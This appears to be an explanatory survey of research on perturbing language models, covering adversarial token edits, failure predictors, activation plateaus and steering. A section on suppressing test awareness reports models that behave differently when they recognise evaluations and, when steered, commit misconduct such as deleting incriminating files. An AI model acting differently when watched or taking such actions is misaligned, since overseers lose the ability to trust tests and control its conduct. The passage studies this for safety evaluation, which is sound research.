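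This difference is unsurprising, since HotFlip selects tokens for this purpose. The attack also lowered CKA further and raised intrinsic dimension more in GPT-2. This result is more informative because it shows that the same number of edits in the same places can cause internal changes of different sizes. But the comparison doesn't show whether the attack did more damage because it moved the states farther or because it moved them in a worse direction.

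The gradient by itself poorly predicted which token would do the most damage. With a shortlist of one token, the attack reached only 8.91, not far above the random control. With a shortlist of 100, it reached 11.65, so most of its strength came from trying the candidates.

### The distance to a different answer

At the very end of the model, there is a simple formula for the effect of a move. Ignoring the final rescaling, the logit of token $i$ is $w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is that token's row in the output matrix. If $y$ is the correct token, $j$ is a competitor and the state moves by $\delta$, the gap between their logits changes by

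$$\Delta m = (w_y - w_j) \cdot \delta$$

Only the part of the move along $w_y - w_j$ affects this gap. Suppose that vector has length 1.5 and the gap is 3. A move of length 2 directly against it reduces the gap to zero, while a move of length 200 at right angles to it leaves the gap at 3. The second move could still change the answer by putting a third token ahead, since the gap to each competitor depends on a different vector.

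Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, used this geometry to define the Token Constraint Bound, an estimate of how far the final state can move in any direction before the output probabilities change by more than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2 \, \|w_i - \mu\|^2}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_j o_j w_j$$

Here $o_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and $\mu$ is the probability-weighted average of the output vectors. If only two tokens are possible and their output vectors are a distance $D$ apart, the bound is $2.8\,\varepsilon/D$ when each has a 50% chance. It rises to $7.9\,\varepsilon/D$ when one has a 90% chance and to $71\,\varepsilon/D$ at 99%, so a confident model can tolerate a larger move.

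However, the bound concerns the whole set of probabilities and doesn't track which token comes first. If many tokens are equally likely and their vectors are equally far from the average, quadrupling the number of tokens doubles the bound, even though the slightest nudge could change which one the model chooses. Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B show this weakness. Across 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens in contention and −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits, so predictions with a higher bound tended to have a smaller lead. Across 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions, the bound's correlation was 0.62 with that gap and only 0.08 with the number of contending tokens. The bound is therefore a reasonable guide to how easily an answer will flip only when the model is already confident.

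It is also a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small changes. The experiments set $\varepsilon$ to 1, which is a large change, since two sets of probabilities can be at most about 1.41 apart on this scale. The values are therefore useful for comparing prompts but not reliable as literal safe distances.

A stable prediction may still be wrong. On one grade-school maths problem, Llama answered correctly with a bound of 8.2. Adding the clarification "7 days" to the question led to a wrong answer and raised the bound to 47. Removing the worked examples and telling the model to break the problem down algebraically also led to a wrong answer, with a bound of about 49,000. Although this is only one problem, it shows why stress tests need separate measures of correctness and stability.

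### Margin, displacement and gain

Every layer of a model alters the difference between the clean and perturbed runs. Hu, Wang and colleagues studied when this difference leads to a wrong answer in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026). They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with six published rewrites, including red herrings and cleft sentences such as "It was 12 apples that Mia picked". Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, then got 193 of their 2,394 rewrites wrong (8.1%). Gemma 4 31B answered 428 correctly, then got 185 of their 2,568 rewrites wrong (7.2%). The researchers compared states at the last token of the prompt, which avoids having to align the other tokens between the two versions.

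Their first attempt at prediction, which failed, used the gradient of the margin halfway through Qwen's layers to estimate how much of the margin each rewrite would remove. They expected a wrong answer when the estimated loss was larger than the margin. The estimate had an AUC of 0.683, while the clean margin alone reached 0.869. The clean margin depends only on the original question, so ignoring the rewrite gave better predictions. The estimated loss almost never exceeded the margin, even though about one rewrite in twelve led to a wrong answer. The size of the displacement at that depth was no better as a predictor, with an AUC of 0.462, slightly below chance. A linear estimate from one position couldn't capture the effect of the remaining 32 layers.

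Hu and colleagues then measured the difference between the runs at the beginning and end of a short window of later layers. Their final predictor combines three quantities:

- The clean margin $M$ is the lead of the correct answer on the original question.
- The incoming displacement $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed states where the window begins.
- The gain $G$ is the distance at the end of the window divided by the distance at the beginning.

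If the two states are 40 apart at the beginning and 60 apart at the end, the gain is 1.5. A logistic regression turns the three numbers into a probability of failure. A small margin, a large displacement and a high gain all increase the predicted risk.

The researchers tested the predictor on families of rewrites and questions they had not used to fit it. It reached an AUC of 0.953 for Qwen, using layers 52 to 54 of 64. For Gemma, it reached 0.910 using layers 38 to 45 of 60, compared with 0.787 for the clean margin alone. The same three quantities therefore work for several kinds of rewrite. But the researchers chose both layer ranges by scanning results from the same MMLU questions, which may have inflated the scores somewhat.

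In a later, stricter test, Hu and colleagues fixed the predictor for Qwen in advance, then used it to search for risky rewrites of 241 new MMLU questions without seeing the model's answers to those rewrites. The rewrites it selected failed 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those it rated low risk.

The predictor can also distinguish between rewrites of the same question, which the clean margin can't do. On Qwen, 92 questions had both successful and failed rewrites. When a failed rewrite was compared with a successful one for the same question, the failed one had the larger incoming displacement 68% of the time and the higher gain 78% of the time. The size of the move therefore helps predict failure, but how the difference grows in the late layers predicts it better. Adding the two measures on a common scale identified the failed rewrite 81% of the time.

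Results were weaker on ReClor, a set of reading-comprehension questions that require logical reasoning. Without refitting, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.926 for Qwen, while the clean margin alone reached 0.956. The predictor also gave an average failure rate of 10%, but the real rate was 2.5%. Replacing the gain with the distance at the end of the window raised the AUC to 0.978, but the researchers tried this version only after seeing the first result. All these figures are imprecise because there were only 15 failures among the 604 rewrites.

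Some of the MMLU failures may also be reasonable responses to a changed question. In an AI-assisted check of 100 questions, Hu and colleagues applied a strict standard for whether each rewrite preserved the task, and no cleft sentence or "compound" rewrite met it. The two cleft families had the highest failure rates on Qwen, 9.5% and 11.8%. The predictor did about as well on the rewrites that met the standard, with an AUC of 0.953, but only 19 of those were failures. The predictor may therefore detect that the model's answer is about to change, whether or not the change is a mistake.

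### Equal moves with opposite effects

Gain measures how much longer the difference between two runs becomes, but not which way it turns. Hu and colleagues split the change across the window into two parts. Let $\delta_a$ be the difference between the clean and perturbed states at the beginning and $\delta_b$ the difference at the end. Then

$$\delta_b = (1 + q)\,\delta_a + r, \qquad r \perp \delta_a$$

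The number $q$ describes how much the difference grows or shrinks along its original direction, and $r$ is the part at right angles to it. If $\rho$ is the length of $r$ divided by the length of $\delta_a$, the gain satisfies

$$G^2 = (1 + q)^2 + \rho^2$$

Suppose the difference is (1, 0) at the start of the window and ends at (1, 1) in one case and (1, −1) in another. Both cases have $q = 0$, $\rho = 1$ and a gain of about 1.41. But if the readout is (0, 1), so that the margin depends only on the second coordinate, the first move adds 1 to the margin and the second subtracts 1. If the clean margin was 0.5, it rises to 1.5 in the first case, which makes the answer safer, and falls to −0.5 in the second, which makes the answer wrong.

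Hu and colleagues prove more generally that displacement and gain can't determine the effect on a linear readout. The proof shows only that this problem is possible, so they checked whether it occurs in real models by comparing failed and successful rewrites of the same questions in Qwen. Between layers 52 and 54, the squared gain was on average 0.44 higher for failures, and the sideways term $\rho^2$ accounted for 0.38 of that. The pattern didn't continue to the output. Between layers 54 and 56, sideways growth was slightly lower for failures.

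They then changed the direction without changing the size. They paired failed and successful rewrites of the same question and swapped their sideways directions, keeping $\delta_a$, $q$ and $\rho$ fixed. Giving the failed rewrite the successful one's direction corrected the answer in 33 of 44 cases (75%), while random sideways directions, matched for the size of the edit, corrected about 39%. The reverse swap made 34% of successful rewrites fail, compared with about 1% for random directions. The gap between the two random rates, 39% and 1%, would make sense if only a few directions are harmful, because a random change would often remove a harmful direction but rarely create one.

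*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) provides separate evidence that direction matters. The study tried to change the value of one timer in states that encode two, by moving each state in a direction learned from other examples. A linear probe then read the intended value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% for random moves of the same length. This probe result does not show whether the model's answers also changed.

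A direction-sensitive estimate can also work much better late in the model than it did halfway through. On ReClor, Hu and colleagues copied the perturbed state at layer 54 into Qwen's clean run, which changed the margin by 0.90 on average. A linear estimate of this change, based on the gradient, was off by 0.18 on average. Adding the estimate to the three-part predictor, refitted on ReClor, raised its AUC from 0.974 to 1.000. But this perfect score is based on only 14 failures, and computing the estimate requires a clean run and the correct answer. Copying one state also didn't reproduce the full effect of the rewrite, because the rewrite had changed the states at other positions too. The two effects differed by 0.39 on average.

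### Repairing a failure, and changing the answer order

If the direction of a move matters, and not only its size, then moving a failed run's internal state towards that of its clean counterpart should correct the answer more often than a random move of the same size. Hu and colleagues tested this on the output of the layer 54 attention block in Qwen, at the last token.

The first version of the test averaged the effect over all rewrites of ReClor questions and showed no clear benefit. The confidence intervals for all three families of rewrite included zero. Restoring the clean output reduced the final displacement by about 10%, but bringing the runs closer together wasn't enough to improve the average answer. Further analysis suggested that the correction helped when a rewrite had lowered the margin and did harm when a rewrite had raised it, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

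Hu and colleagues then restricted the test to failures and fixed the procedure before trying it on 250 new ReClor questions. The correction repaired 13 of 27 failures. Random changes of the same size repaired none in 108 attempts, four for each failure. The correction still had no clear average effect across all rewrites. The 27 failures came from only 21 questions, and no family reached the 20 failures that the researchers had set as a minimum for firm conclusions. The same language model wrote and screened the rewrites, so it might have missed some changes of meaning.

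In an experiment on Gemma, the researchers edited the state at layer 38, using directions that led back to the clean state in other examples. They compared these with artificial mirror images that had the same length and moved the state equally close to its own clean version. In 38 of 48 cases, the mirror images reduced the displacement later in the model more than the real directions did, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Neither kind repaired more than about 5% of failures, which is further evidence that reducing displacement is different from restoring the answer.

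The researchers next showed Qwen each ReClor question and its rewrites with the answer options in four orders, moving every option along one place each time. They kept only the 189 questions whose original version it answered correctly in all four orders. Among the 538 rewrites of these questions, 32 failed in at least one order. Of those, 28 failed in just one order, three in two orders, one in three and none in all four.

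A model that was guessing among four options because it had lost the content of the question would fail in about three of the four orders. Failing in only one suggests that these rewrites usually left enough information for a correct answer, and that the wording caused an error only when combined with a particular order. However, the selection favoured questions that the model answered reliably. It excluded 12 of the 27 earlier failures because the model got the original question wrong in another order.

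In the order test, Hu and colleagues also checked whether the successful repairs worked merely by pushing the model towards a letter, such as B, whatever the question. They tried corrections borrowed from other questions with the same correct letter. These repaired failures in 10 of 148 attempts, compared with 16 of 37 for each question's own correction and none of 148 for random changes. A general push towards the letter may contribute, but it doesn't explain most of the repairs.

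Each of these corrections used a clean run with the same option order. When the researchers instead inserted clean output from the original order into a run with reordered options, Qwen chose the old letter in 400 of 1,614 cases, compared with 8 without the edit. This edit was typically about five times as large as the matched correction, so their effects aren't directly comparable. Still, a clean state can be a misleading reference if the answer options have been reordered.

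### Right answers from shifted states

A model's state can also move substantially while its answer stays correct. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, studied five models that process images and text, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was given an image and two captions and had to choose the matching caption. In the stress condition, the wrong caption changed an object, an attribute, a relation or the arrangement of the scene. The researchers kept only the items that a model answered correctly with the captions in both orders, 79% to 85% of the total.

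The researchers recorded each model's internal state just before the answer and measured its cosine distance from a reference state for the correct caption. They compared the stress condition with a control in which the second caption was a harmless rewording of the first. In all five models, the stress captions moved the state farther than the control captions did. The table gives the average distances at one layer per model.

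| Model | Rewording | Stress caption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 0.065 | 0.133 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.136 | 0.266 | 0.129 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.003 | 0.041 | 0.038 |

These distances can't rank the models by robustness. A harmless rewording moved Qwen3VL-8B's state farther than a false caption moved the state of any other model, yet Qwen3VL-8B chose correctly in both orders about as often as Qwen3VL-2B (84% for each). Zhao and colleagues also measured each model at the layer where it responded most strongly to stress captions, so the layer differs between models, and choosing it this way may exaggerate the effect.

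Differences in confidence don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers kept only the half of the items whose margins were most similar in the stress and control conditions, the difference remained positive for every model. It fell from 0.038 to 0.025 for InternVL3-2B and rose slightly for Qwen3VL-8B.

The larger movement may reflect the model telling the captions apart rather than fragility, as Zhao and colleagues warn. In the control, both captions are true, while in the stress condition one is false, and a model that detects the difference should have a different internal state. Testing for fragility would require checking whether items with larger movements are more likely to fail under a further perturbation.

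## Perturbing internal states and weights directly

Rewording a question changes the states at many positions and layers together, and the experimenter can't choose how far or in which direction they move. Editing a state or a weight directly gives the experimenter that control but makes the test somewhat less realistic.

Changing the input shows how the model handles text that someone might write. Changing an internal state at one layer and position shows how the later layers respond to that exact change. Changing a weight affects how the model processes every later input, so it can show which inputs the model handles with shared mechanisms, even if the experimenter doesn't know where in the model those mechanisms are.

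### Rotating a state

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, perturb states in five steps:

1. Run the model on a short text and record the state $a$ at the last token of an early layer.
2. Choose a direction $d$ and remove the part of it that lies along $a$, leaving $d_\perp$.
3. Rotate $a$ towards $d_\perp$ by an angle $\alpha$, keeping its length the same.
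4. Put the rotated state back into the model and run the remaining layers.
5. Measure how far the state near the end of the model has moved, then repeat with larger angles and plot the results.

The formula for the rotated state is

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

For example, rotating the state (10, 0) by 30° towards (0, 1) gives (8.7, 5), which still has length 10. Adding 5 units in the new direction would instead give (10, 5), which has length 11.2, and any effect on the output might come from the extra length. Researchers call the rotation a norm-matched perturbation, because "norm" means a vector's length.

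The plot is usually almost flat for small angles and then rises steeply. The flat part is an activation plateau, a range of changes to the state that the later layers largely cancel or barely respond to. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which the response first crosses a chosen threshold.

### Plateaus and stable regions

In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described these plateaus in the smallest GPT-2. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied them by moving in a straight line from one prompt's state to another's. They recorded the two last-token states, $A$ and $B$, after the first layer, replaced $A$ with $A + t(B - A)$ for 50 values of $t$ from 0 to 1, and measured the change in the final state.

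Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", Qwen2-0.5B's output barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then barely changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly even rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy separate stable regions, within which small changes have little effect, and that similar prompts probably share one. However, the curves show each change as a share of the total, so the even curve doesn't by itself show that the total change was small.

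The researchers then tried 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, so models learn the plateaus. Janiak's team saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotations rather than straight lines, so the exception may depend on the method or the version of the model.

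Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that the stability builds up gradually, with each successive layer of GPT-2 Large making the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. To find the source, they replaced the output of every attention block with its average over all the steps between the two prompts, so that attention could no longer respond to the change. The plateaus remained, but they disappeared when the same was done to the MLP blocks. These results help explain why a displacement early in a model can be a poor predictor of what happens at the output.

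### States that no text produces

The main objection to these experiments is that they may create internal states that no input would produce. In ordinary use, each layer receives only states that the previous layers have computed from text. If a rotation creates a quite different state, the model's response may reveal little about how it normally processes text.

Norm matching at least keeps perturbed states from becoming unusually long or short. Another option is to interpolate between two real states, so that both ends of the path come from actual text. But states along a straight line between them can still be too short. The midpoint between two perpendicular states of length 10, for example, has a length of only 7.1. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided this by rotating from one state to the other and adjusting the length gradually.

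Even with the right length, a point halfway between the states for "very" and "in" may not correspond to any text. When the two prompts are unrelated, the far end of the path is also partly artificial, because the later layers receive the last state of one passage together with the earlier words of another.

Heimersheim co-wrote all the plateau studies described so far. A team mostly from the interpretability company Goodfire tested the realism of artificial states with a different method. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew a circle around the origin through a real state, sent the points on it through one or more layers, and examined the closed curve that came out. They measured two things at each point:

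- Norm growth is the length of the output state divided by the length of the input state.
- Speed is how far the output moves for a small step around the circle.

The layers bring neighbouring states relatively close together where the speed is lower than in the surrounding area. Finlayson and colleagues call these low-speed areas basins. They found that real states lie in basins, and that norm growth is also modest around them, with areas of high growth on either side.

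The study compared real states with three kinds of artificial ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. The first kind had realistic norms but random directions. The second shuffled each coordinate among real states, which preserves each coordinate's average and variance. The third came from a Gaussian distribution with the same averages and covariances as real states. The first kind fell outside the low-growth area, so a realistic norm alone wasn't enough to place a state inside it. The other two kinds fell inside, but the norms of many of these states shrank as they passed through a layer, while those of real states usually grew. At the best layer for each model, norm growth alone distinguished real states from Gaussian ones with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997. The separation was much weaker at some other layers, and close to chance near the end of Llama and Qwen.

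The researchers also drew circles through pairs of states. Between two real states, the speed usually rose to a peak. This peak acts as a barrier because the layers push apart the states on either side of it. Two shuffled or Gaussian states usually shared a single basin with no barrier. On 128 new pairs, barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996. The later layers can therefore process artificial states differently from real ones even when the two match in length, average and covariance.

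States built from more meaningful parts have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a state as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built states from such directions, matching real states in how often each direction is active and how similar the directions are to one another. The plateaus around these states were still less pronounced than those around real ones.

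These results support the objection but also suggest a partial answer. As artificial states passed through more layers in Finlayson's experiments, their norm growth became more like that of real states. The researchers interpret this as error correction, with the layers drawing unusual states back towards the basins. If so, the response to an artificial state reveals a mechanism that may also absorb small disturbances in ordinary runs. This interpretation is tentative, since a normal growth rate doesn't show that a state has regained a sensible meaning, and the researchers call their work largely exploratory.

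They also tested whether the basins matter for the model's output by steering it, which means adding a vector to its states to change its behaviour. The vector was the average state for Chinese text minus the average for English text. On 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, the best fixed strength made Llama's most probable next token Chinese 68.1% of the time. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the state landed in the neighbouring basin, raised this to 69.1%. The most effective strength for each token, found by trial, gave 79.1%. On other web text, choosing the strength by basin raised the figure from 74.8% to 77.9%. The location of the basins therefore contains some useful information about the output, but the improvement was small.

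### Which directions break a plateau

When a test compares two artificial changes of the same size, the result depends less on how realistic the changes are, but it then depends on the choice of baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel reported that GPT-2 reacted sooner when its state was moved towards another real state than when it was moved in a random direction. Giglemiani and colleagues later found a similar difference. On average, the output changed fastest after about 41 steps towards a real state and 52 steps towards a random one.

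Lee (2024) found a flaw in the original comparison. Its directions came from subtracting the starting state from a target, so each step removed part of the starting state as well as adding something new. Giglemiani's directions have the same form. Heimersheim later added a note to the 2024 post, expressing less confidence in the result and suggesting that the baseline might explain most of the difference.

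Earlier work had found that replacing a state in GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect copy disrupted the model much more than a random change of the same size. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), the paper based on Lee's experiments, used random directions that better resembled the variation among real states. The autoencoder's errors no longer seemed unusually harmful when compared with this better baseline.

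Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a stricter test of the theory that models store concepts in superposition, meaning that they represent more concepts, or features, than their states have dimensions. If so, the directions for different features can't all be perpendicular, and each active feature produces a little noise along the others. To compute reliably, the model would have to suppress this noise while still responding to the features themselves. A move along one feature direction should therefore break the plateau more easily than an equally large move split between two feature directions.

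The test compares pairs of directions. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the parts of a move along the two directions, each divided by the size of move that breaks the plateau in that direction alone. The researchers fit the exponent $p$ in

$$|x_1|^p + |x_2|^p = 1$$

to the points at which mixtures of the two directions break the plateau. If $p = 2$, the points form a circle, and an even mixture works as well as either direction alone. If $p$ is larger, the mixture has to go farther. Dividing by each direction's own breaking point means that the exponent doesn't simply record which directions are most sensitive.

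The researchers rotated states at layer 2 and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. They used three kinds of candidate feature direction. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for perturbations that change later states as much as possible, and the third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder. The three baselines were random directions, the principal components along which real states vary most, and random-difference directions. Random-difference directions are averages of 30 differences between unrelated texts, so they are built like contrastive directions but without a shared concept. The table gives the exponents for Gemma-2-9B.

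| Type of direction | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The strongest evidence is the contrast between the first row and the random-difference row, because the directions in these rows differ mainly in whether the paired texts share a concept. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, since their interval overlaps those of all three baselines. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models and under changes to the layers, threshold and measure of response. As the researchers rotated 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median exponent fell steadily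 from about 2.4 to 2.0.

However, the effect is small. If each of two directions breaks the plateau at 20° on its own, then with an exponent of 2.3 an even mixture breaks it at about 21°. If the two thresholds were completely independent, the mixture would break it at 29°.

Imperfect candidate directions may explain why the exponent is so low. In a two-layer toy model with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. But the toy model is very different from a language model, so this shows only that the explanation is possible.

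Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest other possible causes for the plateaus. Training may make models robust to small changes, or the layers may return unusual states to the region that real states occupy. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature, since preliminary experiments that searched for the directions with the highest exponents found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

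### Changing the weights with one example

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) briefly train a model on a single altered example, then check which other examples change with it. They reason that if a model uses one representation for several inputs, damaging it through one input should affect the others. This method doesn't require choosing directions.

For example, they might take "A duck quacks" and train the model to prefer the nonsense word "glam" to "duck" in that sentence. If $o$ is the original word, $a$ the altered word and $C$ the surrounding text, the training minimises

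$$L = \log p(o \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

usually for only one to five steps. The researchers then measure how much the training has changed the odds of the altered word in another sentence $C'$:

$$R = \log \frac{\tilde p(a \mid C')\,/\,\tilde p(o \mid C')}{p(a \mid C')\,/\,p(o \mid C')}$$

Here $p$ and $\tilde p$ are the model's probabilities before and after training. If the odds of "glam" against "duck" in "The duck led her ducklings" rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then $R$ is 4.6. If $R$ stays near zero in sentences about eating duck, the model distinguishes the animal from the food.

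Rozner and Shain tried this on 20 ambiguous nouns in five models that predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. The AUC for distinguishing pairs of uses with the same sense from those with different senses ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 in the same models with random weights.

Another experiment tested whether models distinguish the "-er" in "teacher" from the "-er" in "taller". In RoBERTa-large, training on one example changed others of the same kind by 1.73 on average, and examples of the other kind by only 0.003. With random weights, changes spread mainly between words that shared a token, whichever kind of "-er" they contained. This control shows that the distinction isn't built into the model's architecture or created by the method, as can happen with probes.

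The strictest controls come from an experiment on grammar in Pythia 1.4B. In "I know who the man liked", the word "who" supplies the missing object of "liked", a pattern that linguists call a filler-gap construction. The researchers trained the model to continue this sentence with "him" instead of a full stop. They then tested other filler-gap constructions, such as "Who the man liked was". Each control addressed a different alternative explanation:

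- The test sentences used different target words from the training sentence, so a general preference for "him" couldn't explain the result.
- Nearly identical sentences without a gap, such as "I know that the man liked", showed how much of the change came from similar wording.
- The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 23.58 to 23.60, which rules out widespread damage.

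In the fully trained model, the change spread much more strongly to other filler-gap sentences than to the controls. At step 512, early in training, it had spread about equally to both. A difference had begun to appear by step 2,000, so the model seems to have relied on similar words at first and learned a general pattern later.

This method shows that examples share something in the model, but not where it is or how the model encodes it, because the training can change any weight. It also works less well for words of several tokens, which would make it harder to use with typos. Simply comparing internal states can work better. Cosine similarity at the best layer distinguished the two kinds of "-er" better than this method did in all five models, although choosing that layer required knowing the right answers. The weight-based method has the advantage of testing the effect of a change rather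 than a resemblance between states.

### Suppressing a model's representation of being tested

Steering can also test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes one such experiment. Anthropic chose 14 vectors that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder directions with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between pairs of prompts, for example one describing an AI being tested and one describing an AI talking to a user. Anthropic then steered the model in the opposite direction at every token.

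The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting incriminating files. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering with each vector made these remarks less common, and some vectors led to misconduct. Most vectors produced misconduct rates between 0% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%. Steering along ten random autoencoder directions reduced the remarks less and caused no misconduct. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

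The results with random directions are evidence that not every strong disturbance causes misconduct. But Anthropic matched the size of these directions only to the other autoencoder directions, not to the four vectors made from prompts. It also adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effect that kept the output coherent. In one case, the steered model deleted files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering might simply have impaired its reasoning. The off-distribution objection also applies, since a model in an artificial state may not behave like one that sincerely believes a scenario is real.

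The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misconduct rose from zero to a few percent, but in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly, sometimes misbehaving more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that its behaviour also improved during training in ways that don't depend on recognising them.

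*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also describes this kind of steering, which can either induce or suppress signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning. To test steering against a known correct result, Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often during evaluations than in ordinary use. Steering made the model behave during evaluations as it did in ordinary use, even though the steering vector came from the model before this training. This shows that the technique can work, but a deliberately trained habit may be easier to remove than one that developed by itself.

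Newer models also seem to distinguish tests from real use internally. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely separate the two, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

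## Which layer is responsible for a failure

When a typo makes a model get a maths problem wrong, the typo has usually changed the model's internal states at every layer. Someone who wants to explain or fix the error may ask which layer is responsible, but that question has at least three meanings. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*:

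- Sensitivity is how much the clean and perturbed states differ at a layer.
- Causality is how often copying the clean state into that layer restores the right answer.
- Repair is how much a small trained correction at that layer improves accuracy on perturbed problems.

Labiosa and colleagues measured all three across the layers of five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, mostly on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems. They perturbed the problems with typos, scanning errors, altered spacing, swapped upper and lower case, speech-like errors and homophones. The three maps peaked at different layers, and on some models the first two ran in opposite directions, so the most damaged layer is not necessarily the best one to fix.

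### Two ways for a disturbance to spread

To measure sensitivity, the researchers averaged each run's states over all tokens and took the cosine distance between the clean and perturbed averages. Averaging avoids having to match tokens between the two versions, although it can hide a large change at a single word. If $D_0$ is the distance at the start of the model and $D_{\mathrm{last}}$ the distance at the final layer, the share of the disturbance that the model removes is

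$$\frac{D_0 - D_{\mathrm{last}}}{D_0}$$

Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B showed a pattern called spike-and-suppress, in which the distance was large in the early layers and later layers removed 21% to 60% of it, depending on the model and perturbation. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed late accumulation, in which a small early distance grew with depth. These three models removed at most about 5% of the initial distance, except with homophones, where they removed 35% to 40%.

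Late accumulation was stronger in larger models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average distance in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the shallowest third. The ratio was 2.9 for the 7B version and 4.1 for the 14B version. Two Llama models showed the same trend, but two families are too few to establish a general effect of size.

The pattern doesn't show which model is more fragile. In a test with three other kinds of typing error, Llama's final distance was about five times Phi's, but Llama kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers, while Phi kept 60% to 72%.

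### Restoring the clean state

To make the causality map, Labiosa and colleagues took problems that a model solved in the clean version but failed in the perturbed one. They copied the model's state from the clean run into the perturbed run, one layer at a time, and counted how many answers became correct.

They also ran a validity check, called an identity patch, that many patching studies omit. It copies in the clean states at every layer at once, which should make the perturbed run behave like the clean one. If the answer is still wrong, the procedure has failed to restore something. For example, a typo may have changed the number of tokens, so the copied states end up at the wrong words. The researchers treated a model's results as confirmed only if the identity patch recovered at least 80% of failures.

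| Model | Failures recovered with all layers restored | Correlation between sensitivity and causality |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.39 |

In the two models that passed, patching worked best in the early layers, around layers 1 to 8. The negative correlations mean patching tended to work best where the clean and perturbed states differed least.

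These correlations are less certain than their reported p-values of below 0.001 suggest. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so the roughly 32 layers of each model contain only about as much information as three to five independent ones. Even with five independent layers, two unrelated maps would rank the layers in exactly the same or exactly the opposite order one time in 60, so a p-value below 0.001 isn't believable. The negative correlation is also confirmed on only two models.

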